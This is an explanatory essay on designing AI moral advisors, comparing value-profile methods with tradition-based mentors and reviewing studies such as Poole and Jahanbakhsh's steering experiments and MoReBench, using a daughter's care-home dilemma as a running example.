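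The researchers extracted 3,783 expressions of value, such as concern for a particular brother's emotional well-being, from people's and models' explanations. Software and five human annotators reduced these to 60 values. People and models shared nine of their ten most frequent values, but the models relied on them far more heavily. The top ten made up 81.6% of the models' mentions and 35.2% of people's. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. The models mentioned some values too rarely, including inclusivity, communication and child welfare.

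A designer who sees these figures knows what to fix. Traditions would be harder to count this way, because someone who writes that family comes first could be a Confucian, a care ethicist or neither. But an audit can only detect whether an advisor neglects the values on its list. If the auditor used the six moral foundations, an advisor could ignore the daughter's wish for a working life of her own and still look balanced.

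Value dimensions can also make individual decisions easier to inspect. *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that compares possible responses on specific attributes and chooses the response that best fits the user. Someone who disagrees with the choice can look for the attribute on which the comparison went wrong.

A shared list may also help people understand each other. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Value Alignment of Large Language Models* (Guo, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes two imagined people who disagree about banning cosmetic surgery for minors. One gives priority to self-direction and thinks young people should learn to make choices about their own bodies. The other cares more about benevolence and security and wants to protect them from irreversible harm. Here the value profiles explain the disagreement, but profiles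 can also rule out differing priorities as the cause. In the earlier example of centering, the daughter and her brother both rated dependability highest. If they quarreled about the care home, their profiles would suggest some other cause, perhaps how good each thinks the home is or what each believes a dependable child would do.

### From a questionnaire to advice

Poole and Jahanbakhsh's method shows how an advisor might use a profile. It starts from the user's nineteen centered scores, u, on the 57-item questionnaire.

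A language model then gives each value a relevance score, r, which is 1 if the value is central to the user's question, 0.5 if it is partly relevant and 0 if it is irrelevant. If every value gets a 0, as with a purely factual question, the advisor answers without any personalization. Otherwise it multiplies the two scores for each value:

s = u × r

The two values with the highest s become the targets. Poole and Jahanbakhsh stopped at two because targeting more tended to dilute the effect of each one and risked making the model's answers less coherent. With invented scores, the daughter's question about the care home might look like this:

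| Value | Her priority (u) | Relevance (r) | u × r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependability | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Tradition | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Self-direction | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Security | −0.3 | 1 | −0.3 |

The advisor would stress dependability and tradition. Self-direction matters more to the daughter than tradition does, but the advisor would leave it out because the model rated it only partly relevant. If the model had given it a 1, its product would be 0.6 and it would replace tradition. The advisor would then stress one value that seems to favor keeping her promise and another that favors getting her working life back. The same model rates relevance for every user, though Poole and Jahanbakhsh acknowledge that people may see different values at stake in the same situation. The daughter is losing her job, so she would probably rate self-direction as more than partly relevant.

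The method also has the advisor give less weight to up to two relevant values that the user ranks below average. For the daughter, that means security. She may have scored low on it because she doesn't worry much about her own safety. But security here includes her father's safety when he wanders at night, and the calculation doesn't distinguish between the two.

Once the calculation has picked the two values, the model still has to decide what they require. In the experiments, it was instructed to recommend one option clearly, in two to four sentences, without naming the values. The daughter would therefore receive only a short recommendation, and the model would take the most contestable step in the reasoning itself. A designer could keep the same calculation but instruct the model to show her the two values and leave the decision to her.

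Poole and Jahanbakhsh tried three ways of making a model express the target values:

- Prompting puts the names and definitions of the two values into the model's instructions, along with any values to play down.
- Activation steering changes the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. The researchers compared the activations for pairs of answers, one expressing a value and the other not, to find a direction associated with that value. They then added that direction to some of the model's layers while it wrote.
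- Fine-tuning trains a small add-on for each value, called an adapter, and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The training raises the probability of answers that express the value relative to answers that don't. The researchers used a technique called LoRA for the adapters and another called DPO for the training.

### How closely the advice matched the profiles

For the test, Poole and Jahanbakhsh had language models write 1,501 dilemmas in which two values conflict and both sides are defensible, and kept 132 for the final evaluation. From a nationally representative sample of 959 Americans, they picked 152 people whose value profiles differed as much as possible. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model by current standards, then advised each person on each dilemma.

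Another model rated how strongly each piece of advice expressed each relevant value, and the researchers compared the order of those ratings with the user's priorities. The rank correlation is 1 if the orders match exactly, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. A third model scored the logic of the advice from 1 to 5.

| Method | Rank correlation with profile | Logical quality |
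|---|---|---|
| No personalization | 0.131 | 4.00 |
| Demographic details | 0.133 | 3.95 |
| Full value profile in the prompt | 0.292 | 3.64 |
| Target values in the prompt | 0.372 | 3.81 |
| Activation steering alone | 0.336 | 3.46 |
| Activation steering plus prompt | 0.478 | 3.16 |
| Fine-tuning alone | 0.377 | 3.70 |
| Fine-tuning plus prompt | 0.522 | 3.41 |

Telling the model a user's age, gender, ethnicity and political affiliation made almost no difference, which supports the argument against relying on group labels. Selecting the relevant values worked better than supplying all nineteen and produced more logical advice. Part of the benefit came from telling the model what to play down, since the correlation fell from 0.363 to 0.295 without that instruction in a separate test. The prompting results followed the same order with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a commercial model, where the correlation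 was 0.064 without personalization, 0.214 with all nineteen values and 0.354 with only the relevant ones.

These correlations measure whether the advice expresses a person's priorities. They don't show that the advice is good or that the person would follow it, and Poole and Jahanbakhsh say they were not trying to predict users' choices.

One of their examples shows a risk of matching advice more closely to a user's profile. A user is offered a six-month residency to produce a series about street vendors, but also organizes medicine deliveries for elderly neighbors and helps with a sister's newborn twins. Without personalization, the model recommends staying at home. The user's profile ranks achievement, self-direction and control over resources highest, and every method that uses the profile recommends the residency. When the prompt includes the two target values, the model adds that arrangements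 seem to be in place for the people left behind, although the user had written that finding replacements would be a scramble and that some real harms could result. The profile was supposed to change how much the neighbors' needs counted, but the model also changed the facts of the user's situation.

Advice matched users' profiles less well when they cared most about self-enhancement values such as power and achievement. For people whose top value was dominance, the correlation was −0.04 without personalization and 0.41 with the best method. For people who cared most about protecting nature, it rose from 0.24 to 0.61. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that steering has to work against the model's cautious, prosocial tendencies. But the first group improved more, so personalization narrowed an existing gap. Unpersonalized advice also reflects certain values, which suit some users much better than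 others.

The decline in logical quality may be partly an artifact of the AI judge. Poole and Jahanbakhsh asked 52 people to rate a sample of the advice by the same criteria. The raters' average score was 4.10 for unpersonalized advice and 3.88 for the method that best matched profiles, a smaller drop than the judge's, from 3.97 to 3.41. The judge may have marked down ambitious or self-interested advice for its content. However, the human raters often disagreed with one another, so their scores are not very reliable either.

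In another check, 51 people rated how strongly pieces of advice expressed particular values, from 1 to 6. Putting the target values in the prompt raised the average rating for those values from 4.44 to 4.62 and left the ratings for other values almost unchanged. This increase is so small that the daughter might not notice any difference between advice written for her and advice written for anyone. Prompting alone was the weakest of the combinations that include the target values, and the researchers did not run this check on the stronger ones.

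If the stronger methods work as intended, they bring a different risk. Poole and Jahanbakhsh warn that people are likely to find advice that matches their values more persuasive, whatever the supplier's motives. A chain of care homes could use the daughter's profile to write her an effective advertisement. The researchers therefore think an advisor should get a person's informed consent before using their profile and let them withdraw that consent later.

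### Sampling the values of many people

An advisor can also use value profiles to represent a population instead of one user. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* proposes a way to do this called Dynamic Moral Profiling. The researchers calculated how often the forum's commenters mentioned each of the 60 values. They then adjusted these frequencies for each topic using a Dirichlet distribution, a statistical model that limits how far any topic can depart from the overall pattern.

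For each dilemma, the method draws as many random profiles as there were human judgments, 32 on average. Each profile contains a few values, such as the three most important, with weights that add up to 1. The model judges the dilemma once for each profile, so the more often people mention a value in disputes of that kind, the more answers it will influence.

The researchers compared the percentage of people who judged the behavior acceptable with the percentage of the model's answers that rated it acceptable. If these were 60% and 38%, the difference would be 22 percentage points. The best existing method, which collects answers from several different models, had an average difference of 22 points. Dynamic Moral Profiling reduced this to 8 points, which the paper reports as a 64.3% improvement. On the dilemmas that divided people most, the difference fell from 31 points to 5. On 300 new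 dilemmas from the same forum, it fell from 24 points to 11.

The researchers tried the same procedure with profiles made of moral foundations, but it did not improve on the existing methods. They think the foundations are too broad to guide a model as well as the 60 values do. This result helps the case for value dimensions in general but not for the best-known scales, because the 60 values came from what people wrote about particular disputes, not from a psychological theory. The 60 values also came from a single English-language forum whose users are comfortable judging strangers.

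The daughter will not want to read 32 answers. A variant of the method combines several profiles into one explanation meant to cover the range of reasonable views. One hundred people compared these combined explanations with ordinary ones and preferred the combined ones 51.6% of the time. They rated the combined explanations clearly higher for including different perspectives and about the same for clarity and usefulness.

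### Strength and conflict

Selecting two values leaves open how strongly the advice should express each one, and what to do when they conflict. In VALUEFLOW, Kim and colleagues found that models are unreliable when they directly score how strongly a text supports or opposes a value on a scale from −10 to 10. For 48% of texts, models disagreed about whether the text supported or opposed a value. Models agreed more when they ranked texts against each other, so VALUEFLOW estimates how strongly an answer expresses a value by ranking the answer among texts with known scores.

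With this measure, Kim and colleagues tested ten models on 32 values, asking for four levels from strong rejection to strong support. Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 responded strongly in both directions, while Claude 4 and Phi-4 moved much less, particularly when told to reject a value such as benevolence. When the researchers asked for two similar values, the effects roughly added up. When the two values were opposed, models tended to favor one and weaken the other. When the instructions set five values at different levels, the value set highest largely determined the result. Models toned down the values they were told to reject but seldom argued against them. An advisor given the daughter's whole profile might therefore write mostly about dependability.

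VALUEFLOW's scores are not comparable between values. A text that scores 6 for both security and tradition does not necessarily support them equally, so combining the scores in a weighted sum is a problem.

Guo and colleagues focus on how values depend on one another. Their method, COUPLE, starts with a draft answer and has a model infer how much priority, from 1 to 5, the draft gives each value. If the result is too far from the user's profile, the model infers how the answer would have differed under the right priorities, based on which values support each other in this case, which conflict and which matter more. It also generates a description of what each value means in the situation before rewriting the answer.

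In their example, the question is whether to abandon school uniforms, and the draft answer defends uniforms on grounds of tradition and discipline. The target profile has self-direction at 5 and hedonism at 4. The model interprets self-direction as expressing one's identity and hedonism as wearing comfortable clothes, and treats the two as compatible, with self-direction taking priority. The new answer supports letting students choose their clothes, mainly for independence and secondarily for comfort.

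On a set of everyday moral dilemmas, COUPLE's answers with DeepSeek-R1 differed from the target priorities by an average of 0.12 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.31 for the next best method. Its accuracy also held up better as the number of values increased from one to five. However, COUPLE depends on a capable model. When Guo and colleagues used it directly with small models, it had no consistent advantage over simpler prompts.

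The daughter might find it most useful that the model spells out each value. The model would have to write down whether dependability means living with her father or making sure that someone looks after him well, and she could object to that definition. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that priority levels for a limited set of values may not capture the richness of what people care about.

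## The case for building advice on named traditions

The daughter's value profile may show that she cares a great deal about dependability. She still has to work out what a dependable daughter would do, and philosophers and religious thinkers have argued about questions like that for thousands of years. An advisor organized by tradition would let her use their arguments.

Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture*, distinguish two problems. The "moral value problem" is to predict how a given population would judge a moral question. The "moral norm problem", which a value score leaves open, is to take a question and a moral theory and produce a judgment with a justification that validly follows from the theory's principles. A system can solve either problem without solving the other. For example, it might predict exactly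 how many Americans would forgive the daughter for using a care home, but be unable to construct a sound argument about whether she should use one.

Their main example is the care foundation in MFT. People who score high on care are troubled by harm, but they may reason about it in different ways. A utilitarian adds up the harm to everyone affected. A Kantian refuses to use a person merely as a means, however much harm that would prevent, and a virtue ethicist asks what a compassionate person would do. All three could get the same care score, so an advisor can't infer from it which action each would think right.

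### Several mentors instead of an oracle

The philosophers Richard Volkman and Katleen Gabriels make a detailed proposal for advice based on traditions in *AI Moral Enhancement*. They start by rejecting a moral oracle, an AI that people obey because it is better at ethics than they are. People could not check its answers without already knowing the right ones. If they relied on it anyway, their judgment would weaken from lack of practice, making its mistakes even harder for them to notice.

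Volkman and Gabriels also doubt that speed and consistency make a machine a better moral judge. Rosa Parks broke the law when she refused to give up her bus seat to a white passenger. An AI that consistently followed the laws and norms of Alabama in 1955 would have advised her to move.

Advisors that work from the user's own values, like the one Savulescu and Maslen proposed, face a dilemma. If the advisor only helps people act more consistently on the values they already have, it respects their differences but doesn't make them much better people. If its designers build in particular moral views, it becomes an oracle again for users who don't share those views, because they can only obey it or ignore it.

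One solution is for the AI to ask questions. Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement When We Could Have a Socrates?*, describes SocrAI, a chatbot that would question users continually about their facts, concepts, logic and ethics. Volkman and Gabriels like the idea of dialogue but find SocrAI too neutral, unlike the real Socrates, who had opinions and argued for them.

Volkman and Gabriels therefore propose a library of AI mentors, each trained in a particular tradition of wisdom. It might include a virtual Confucius, a virtual version of the Stoic Epictetus, and more modern thinkers. The mentors would argue with one another and with the user, and the user would decide what to conclude. Volkman and Gabriels compare the transcript to a book that the user co-writes and edits. They would judge the result as they judge a philosophy student, by how clearly, cogently, profoundly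 and sensitively the user takes part in the conversation.

The daughter might reasonably want something else, because she has to decide soon, and Volkman and Gabriels accept that their system would make moral thinking harder and might leave her without an answer. Their measure of success also suits people who enjoy philosophy. She could become far more articulate about her duties to her father without treating him any better. Volkman and Gabriels say it is an empirical question whether such mentors would improve anyone's moral thinking, and they don't report any trials.

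### Why the mentors should come from traditions

The Scottish philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre gives a reason to think that a mentor needs to belong to a tradition, not just have a point of view.

In *After Virtue* (1981), MacIntyre argued that people now defend their decisions with abstract principles they can no longer justify, and use moral language mainly to manipulate one another, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre* explains. He compared this to the Polynesians' use of taboo when European explorers arrived. They could tell the explorers that certain things were taboo but could no longer explain why. A follower of MacIntyre might make the same complaint about a list of values, which names the daughter's sense of obligation without giving her a reason for it.

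In *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988), MacIntyre argues instead that people reason within traditions. *MacIntyre Narrative Rationality and Faith* (2001) notes that he defines a tradition as an argument extended over time, in which adherents keep revising what they agree on as they answer outside critics and debate among themselves. Their standards for a good reason develop through the same argument. A Confucian and a utilitarian may therefore disagree both about what the daughter should do and about what would settle the question. MacIntyre thinks there is no neutral standpoint from which to judge between them, and that even liberalism, which began by rejecting tradition in the name of universal principles, has become a tradition.

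If MacIntyre is right, an advisor should present a tradition's conclusions together with the reasoning behind them. Telling the daughter only that the Confucian advice is to look after him at home would be nearly useless, because she couldn't tell whether the reasons apply to her.

She would also need examples of people who have acted well. MacIntyre compares learning to reason in a tradition to learning a craft as an apprentice. He imagines a child who agrees to play chess to win candy. At first the child has every reason to cheat, but once the child cares about playing well, there is nothing to gain by cheating. Caring for a parent may be similar. Someone who has never done it may see only the burdens, so a good mentor might describe people who cared for a dying parent well, including those who needed a lot of help.

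Traditions also have precedents, because their adherents have dealt with many hard cases. Thomas Aquinas, for instance, held in the *Summa Theologiae* that a person may be excused from a promise if circumstances have changed. The daughter can ask whether dementia is such a change, which is a more specific question than how much she values dependability.

Finally, a tradition can be wrong by its own standards. Its adherents may run into a problem that their own ideas can't solve, and may find that a rival tradition has a better answer. *MacIntyre Narrative Rationality and Faith* describes how a person could then rationally convert to the rival tradition because it makes better sense of things. MacIntyre's favorite example is Aquinas, who studied both Augustine's theology and Aristotle's philosophy and used each to expose weaknesses in the other. Mentors could do something similar for the daughter.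 A utilitarian mentor might ask a Confucian one what filial piety requires when a parent needs skilled nursing for ten years and has only one child at home. If the Confucian mentor has no good answer, the daughter has learned something about the argument that she couldn't learn from her own scores.

Critics have accused MacIntyre of relativism, arguing that if every tradition has its own standards, nobody can be shown to be wrong. MacIntyre replies that experience can discredit a theory, even though people always interpret experience with some theory in mind. But he thinks this happens rarely, and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nothing in his account guarantees that the better tradition will win. An advisor could use his ideas to show the daughter where each argument is weak, but not to calculate which tradition she should follow.

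### How an Aristotelian might read the promise

MacIntyre worked in the tradition of Aristotle and, from 1984, called himself a Thomist, a follower of Aquinas. The views that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to him suggest how a mentor from this tradition might approach the daughter's case, though he did not discuss it himself.

The mentor would probably begin by questioning her description of the problem. She thinks she has to choose between her own interests and a duty she took on by making a promise. MacIntyre would say that this treats her as an individual who can be separated from her relationships. In his view, people are born with debts to those who came before them. In *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999), he also stresses that everyone starts life helpless and is likely to become infirm through illness or old age. The daughter therefore owed her father care before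 she promised him anything, and the promise was one way of expressing that debt.

The mentor might then ask what her father wanted when he made her promise never to put him in a care home. If he was afraid of being abandoned among strangers, she might still be faithful to him by choosing a home nearby, eating with him most evenings and making sure the staff get to know him. She might fail him by keeping him at her house if exhaustion made her careless or resentful. Aquinas's exception for changed circumstances could excuse her from the living arrangement she promised, but she would still owe her father care.

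This reading also addresses why she should be bound by a promise her father may not remember, which her list of values did not explain. MacIntyre thinks human identity is primarily bodily, and that our relationships last partly because our bodies do. The man who now needs help getting dressed is the same man who raised her, whatever he has forgotten. And because MacIntyre thinks people can flourish only in groups, the mentor would want to know what her brother, other relatives and neighbors are doing to help.

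A designer could record this reading in the earlier table of weights by raising the care home's score for dependability, but no one would have found a reason to do so in the weights themselves.

Another Aristotelian might object that the father meant exactly what he said. Perhaps he had watched his own mother decline in a good care home with attentive visitors, and hated it. The daughter would also be reinterpreting the promise when he can no longer correct her, and her new interpretation would give her back her job. A good mentor would raise this worry with her, too.

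### Advice that teaches

In *Rage against the authority machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) distinguish two ways of learning from advice. Sonja learns by "deference" if Rahij tells her that it is raining and she takes his word for it. She learns by "inspiration" if he points out of the window and she sees the rain for herself. The paper argues that moral advisors should inspire.

They argue in part that understanding carries over to new situations. Someone who knows why stealing from a friend is wrong can work out what to do in an unfamiliar case of theft, while someone who knows only that it is wrong may be lost. They also draw on the philosopher Iskra Fileva, who argues that people owe it to their community to use their own moral judgment, since otherwise they leave the work to others. Virtue ethicists add that a person who always defers to others never gets the practice that good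 character requires.

An "inspiration machine" can ask questions, make claims, explain a doctrine, or point out that the user has been reasoning in line with one, as long as the user treats this as something to think about. Tradition mentors could fit that description. But when Landes and colleagues compare existing designs, they recommend a Socratic advisor like Lara's and iSAGE, a system that would learn from a person's past decisions and opinions to help them understand their own values. Neither argues from a tradition, and iSAGE is more like a value profile than a virtual Confucius. Their paper supports advice that teaches, which a designer could build around either value dimensions or named traditions.

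Naming a tradition might even encourage deference. A devout Catholic who consults a Catholic mentor may just want to be told what the Church teaches. Several mentors who disagree would make deference harder, but people could still choose the one whose answer they wanted, as Sartre's young man could have done in choosing a priest.

On the other hand, Landes and colleagues point out that people think seriously about advice only when they believe it is worth considering. In another of their examples, Sonja laughs when Rahij jokes that she got her statistics wrong, but she has good reason to check them when a colleague with statistical training asks whether she used the right test. For the same reason, the daughter might pay more attention to a hard question if she knew that generations of Confucians had struggled with it.

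### Who chooses the traditions

Someone has to decide which mentors to build. Volkman and Gabriels suggest that developers could add them gradually, as a library adds books, and that the collection as a whole would be nearly as neutral as a good librarian. That is hard to accept if MacIntyre is right that nobody can judge traditions from a neutral position, because then nobody can select them from one either. A library that offers every tradition as one more option for an individual to consider is also a rather liberal institution, and a Catholic or Confucian might object to having their tradition included at all.

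Lists of foundations and values also involve choices about what to include, but users can often see what is missing from a list of named traditions. A Muslim user will notice if there is no Islamic mentor, while few users would notice how narrow the MFQ-2's equality items are. This advantage is smaller for people who do not know the names of the traditions they might want.

The selection could easily favor the West. Volkman and Gabriels do mention Confucius and Buddhism, but most of the thinkers and systems they discuss are Western, and the histories MacIntyre traces in *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* run from Homer and Augustine to modern liberalism. Adding more mentors might not be enough. MacIntyre criticized the modern assumption that any text from any culture can be translated into the language modern people speak to each other. If a chatbot explains filial piety to the daughter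 as "respecting your parents' preferences", it gives a Confucian term a liberal meaning.

Members of the same tradition also disagree with one another. Volkman and Gabriels would allow several competing mentors from one tradition, which fits MacIntyre's view that disputes keep a tradition alive. It also reduces the risk of inferring what a particular person thinks from a label such as "Confucian". But there is no obvious point at which to stop adding mentors. If two Confucian mentors disagree about care homes, each probably has followers who disagree with one another about something else, and the daughter cannot talk to them all. A designer could have one mentor explain the main disagreements, as a good teacher would, but that mentor would have to describe views opposed to its own fairly.

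### Whether models can represent a tradition

Even a well-chosen mentor could be a caricature. In a passage from *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* that Mars Hill Audio quotes, MacIntyre says that to understand another tradition is to try to give "the kind of account which an adherent would give". A mentor that calls every kind act virtuous, or reduces Stoicism to staying calm, would fail this demanding standard.

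Volkman and Gabriels were optimistic because of a project that trained GPT-3, an early language model, on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Experts on Dennett often mistook the model's writing for his. But Dennett was one author who wrote a great deal in modern English. Imitating his prose is also easier than working out what a tradition implies for a new case.

*MoReBench* (2025) tested models on cases of that kind. It is mainly a collection of 1,000 moral dilemmas, but a separate part, MoReBench-Theory, uses 150 scenarios to test whether models can reason within a specified framework. It has 30 scenarios for each of five frameworks: Kantian deontology, Jeremy Bentham's act utilitarianism, Aristotelian virtue ethics, T. M. Scanlon's contractualism and David Gauthier's contractarianism. The last two derive morality from agreement. In Scanlon's theory, an act is wrong if it violates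 principles that nobody could reasonably reject. In Gauthier's, moral rules are those that self-interested people would accept for their mutual benefit.

The researchers recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy to write a rubric, or list of criteria, for each dilemma in the benchmark. A criterion might be that the reasoning identifies a particular person whom the decision affects. The experts weighted each one from −3, for something that would badly damage the reasoning, to +3, for something essential. For MoReBench-Theory, they had to reason only within the given framework. A language model then checked the reasoning that 14 models produced before answering against these criteria. Reasoning that met all the desirable criteria and none of the undesirable ones would score 100.

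| Framework | Average score |
|---|---|
| Kantian deontology | 65.9 |
| Act utilitarianism | 64.8 |
| Aristotelian virtue ethics | 58.0 |
| Gauthier's contractarianism | 56.7 |

Models did significantly better on the top two frameworks in the table than on the bottom two. Their scores on contractualism ranged from 41.3 to 72. *MoReBench* suggests that Kantian and utilitarian arguments may be more common in academic writing, or that training on human preferences may favor them. Another possible explanation is that the scenarios and rubrics for virtue ethics were harder, since each framework had its own.

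The differences between models were much larger. On virtue ethics, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 27.9 and Qwen3-235B scored 74.7. If the daughter had consulted an Aristotelian mentor in 2025, the quality of its reasoning might have depended heavily on which model it used. The scores also don't cover the model's final answer, which is what she would have read. On the main set of dilemmas, the quality of a model's reasoning was only weakly related to the quality of its answer, unless the researchers adjusted for length.

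These results are weak evidence about Confucian, Buddhist or Islamic mentors, because all five frameworks are Western and 83% of the experts came from the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada. Gauthier's contractarianism is also one philosopher's theory rather than a tradition with centuries of commentary.

Later work suggests low scores on this benchmark may understate what models know. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, asked newer models to write their own rubrics for 100 of the main dilemmas. The rubrics from GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 covered 88% and 89% of what the human rubrics contained, while the same models' ordinary answers scored only 68.2 and 70.9. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the human rubrics broke the benchmark's rule that criteria should be general. When they rewrote those rubrics, models' scores rose by an average of 18.4 points.

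However, four small models covered 81% to 86% of the human rubrics, nearly as much as the best models, so listing relevant considerations is apparently not very difficult for models. Zhu and Lazar agree that organizing them into a coherent argument is a separate ability, and a mentor needs that ability most. They also used the main dilemmas, so their findings do not show whether newer models have become better at Aristotelian reasoning.

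Kierans and colleagues make the more basic criticism that MoReBench's rubrics mix criteria about theories with criteria about outcomes and do not set out how a theory should be applied. If a model gives a poor Kantian answer, the score does not show whether the model misunderstood Kant or misapplied a principle it understood. They want experts to build shared, structured descriptions of each theory's principles and typical patterns of reasoning, which researchers could then use to test models.

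This would work better for some frameworks than others. Act utilitarianism has one central principle, and experts could probably agree on how to write it down. But a tradition, in MacIntyre's sense, is an unfinished argument, so any fixed description of Confucianism would leave some Confucians out and would need revising as the argument continued. MoReBench's experts also worked from definitions the researchers gave them and did not have to believe in the framework they were applying. In a test closer to MacIntyre's standard, several practicing Confucians who disagree with one another would read a mentor's advice about the father, and each would judge whether it is an argument a Confucian would make.

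## Proposals that combine the two or replace both

Value dimensions are easy to follow but give the daughter little argument. Traditions have arguments, but a model told only to "be a Kantian" may not produce a good one. Several researchers have therefore combined the two in one system. Others think that single words such as "dependability" and general theories such as Kant's both describe what matters to people poorly, and want AI systems to work from much more specific descriptions.

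### Pairing values with theories

*Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models* (Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens, 2025) crosses four lists of values with eight ethical theories. The lists are MFT, Schwartz's ten values, Geert Hofstede's dimensions of national culture and Milton Rokeach's survey of 36 values. The theories are deontology (the ethics of duty, such as Kant's), utilitarianism, virtue ethics, care ethics, rights ethics, contractarianism, ethical pluralism and pragmatic ethics.

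For each pair, the researchers told a model to imagine that it held the values, discuss the situation and choose one of two answers. The model then had to imagine that it believed the theory, check whether its answer still held, and make a final decision. The researchers described each theory in one sentence and did not specify whether the values or the theory should take priority if they led to different answers.

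The researchers tested all 32 pairs on two fairly small models, using four collections of moral questions on which guessing would score about 50%. Schwartz's values with care ethics had the highest average accuracy, at 62.73% (standard deviation 6.18 points). MFT with deontology was close behind at 62.33% (standard deviation 7.39 points). The 0.4-point gap means little when scores vary this much between models and collections, and some pair would have come first even if all 32 were equally good.

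They then ran the winning pair on twelve models and compared it with simpler instructions. The baseline was to answer without giving any reasoning.

| Instructions to the model | Gain in accuracy over answering directly |
|---|---|
| Explain your reasoning, then answer | 3.6 points |
| Reason with Schwartz's values and care ethics | 3.7 points |
| Reason from first principles | 7.3 points |

The values and the theory together did almost no better than asking the model to explain itself. Reasoning from first principles, which used neither, did twice as well. In this condition, the model broke the situation into basic truths, considered how they bore on the question, and drew a conclusion. (The published wording of these instructions has a space for the correct answer. This is probably left over from a later experiment, in which larger models explained known answers to train a smaller one.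 Models that knew the answers would have scored much higher.)

Individual results also differ widely from the averages. On questions about duties, the model Phi-4 scored 59.5% when it answered directly, 63.3% when it explained its answer, and only 56.4% with the winning pair. On another collection, Mistral-7B improved at each step, from 67.5% to 73.2% to 78.0%.

### Which ingredient helped?

Chakraborty and colleagues argue that a list of values alone would be too abstract to guide a model and a theory alone too rigid. That may be true, but they never tested either on its own, so they assumed the result of the comparison that a designer choosing between value dimensions and traditions most needs.

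The published examples suggest that models sometimes did not apply the theory in their instructions. Of six sample answers to the instructions on Schwartz's values and care ethics, only one uses care ethics. The others use deontology, utilitarianism or consequences in general. In one example, a doctor must give a single organ to either a child or a renowned scientist. The model picks the scientist on the grounds that a utilitarian would try to maximize the benefit to society. If the daughter asked for a care ethicist's view of her promise and got reasoning like this, she would misunderstand care ethics.

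Accuracy here means agreement with a dataset's answers. In the largest dataset, GPT-4 supplied the answers and human annotators checked them. One question is whether "respect for life" supports or opposes putting an injured animal out of its misery. The official answer is "oppose", though a vet who thinks respecting life includes mercy could reasonably disagree. *MoReBench* concentrates on grading models' reasoning because moral dilemmas often have several defensible conclusions. Instructions that help a model match official answers might not improve its advice to the daughter, whose question has no official answer.

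### Giving a theory a character

Seo, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Ethics Training Agents*, came across a more practical reason to combine values with theories. In the system they built, three students discuss the ethics of a new technology with three AI participants, which represent care ethics, deontology and pragmatic ethics, while another AI runs the discussion. In the main study, 45 science and engineering undergraduates imagined designing a smart lens with a tiny camera that extends its wearer's memory.

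In early trials, telling a model to adopt a deontological perspective often produced vague or complicated answers. The designers therefore gave each AI participant an age, a gender, a field of study, a writing style, a short ethical background and a set of value priorities. The care ethicist became a social welfare student who worries about people being left out. The deontologist became a philosophy student who stresses duties and worst cases. The designers made both of them undergraduates so that the real students would argue with them instead of deferring to them as experts. Landes and colleagues also want people to argue with a moral advisor rather than defer to it.

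According to Seo and colleagues, the discussions improved the students' ethical sensitivity, which they measured with survey items such as "I can identify possible downstream consequences of technology decisions". But the designers added all of each character's details at once, so something other than the value priorities may have made the answers clearer. The details also narrow the theory. Deontology does not require anyone to dwell on worst cases, but a student who met only this deontologist might think it does. The daughter would find a Confucian mentor with firm priorities easier to follow than a vague one, but she would be hearing from only one kind of Confucian.

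### Putting traditions on the list of values

Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *VISPA*, combine the two differently, by treating traditions as further entries on a list of values. Their list has 31 entries:

- Schwartz's ten values
- six dimensions of national culture
- seven moral theories, including deontology, virtue ethics, Confucianism and Ubuntu, a southern African ethic of shared humanity
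- four concepts from AI safety, such as truthfulness
- four concepts that Western research tends to neglect: face, karma, honor and spirituality.

For each question, the system picks the six most relevant entries. A model writes a comment for each entry, using the kind of activation steering that Poole and Jahanbakhsh used for single profiles. A second model then combines the comments.

On a set of health questions, Zheng and colleagues measured what share of the relevant values each answer covered. ChatGPT covered 26.7% unaided and 39.1% with VISPA. VISPA gave the best coverage with five of the seven models. With the other two, a rival method in which a model plays several personas did clearly better. Zheng and colleagues also found that choosing six relevant entries worked better than always using Schwartz's ten values. That comparison changed both the list and the way of choosing from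 it, so it does not show whether adding the traditions helped.

VISPA represents Confucianism the same way it represents security, as one direction in which a model's writing can lean. This leaves out the tradition's arguments, which defenders of traditions most want to keep. The mixed list could also be repetitive. For the daughter, "tradition", "Confucianism" and "face" might each produce a comment about duty to parents, filling three of the six places.

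Designers who combine values and theories can reply that they need models to give distinct, usable answers, not to settle what Confucianism is. Seo and colleagues found that naming a theory was not enough. This is a good reason to add detail, but the detail does not have to come from a list of values.

### Thick accounts of values

A thick account of values describes what a value asks of a person in a given context and why it matters. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, argue that both AI systems and institutions such as markets and governments need accounts of this kind. They compare three ways of representing what people care about:

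| Approach | What it records | Example | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences | Which options people choose or rank higher | Recommender systems that maximize engagement | Cannot tell an addiction from something a person cares about |
| Values as text | Words or sentences with no set structure | OpenAI's *Model Spec* | Vague principles fail in new situations, and slogans can take over |
| Thick models of value | Structured descriptions of values and shared norms | Descriptions of what people attend to when they choose | Still mostly theoretical, with few working examples |

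They object that preferences carry too little information. If someone puts a career before relationships, the choice looks the same whether it comes from ambition or social pressure. If the daughter kept her father at home, a record of her preferences would not show whether she did it out of love, guilt or fear of what her relatives would think. People who disagree also can't argue about a ranking the way they can argue about reasons.

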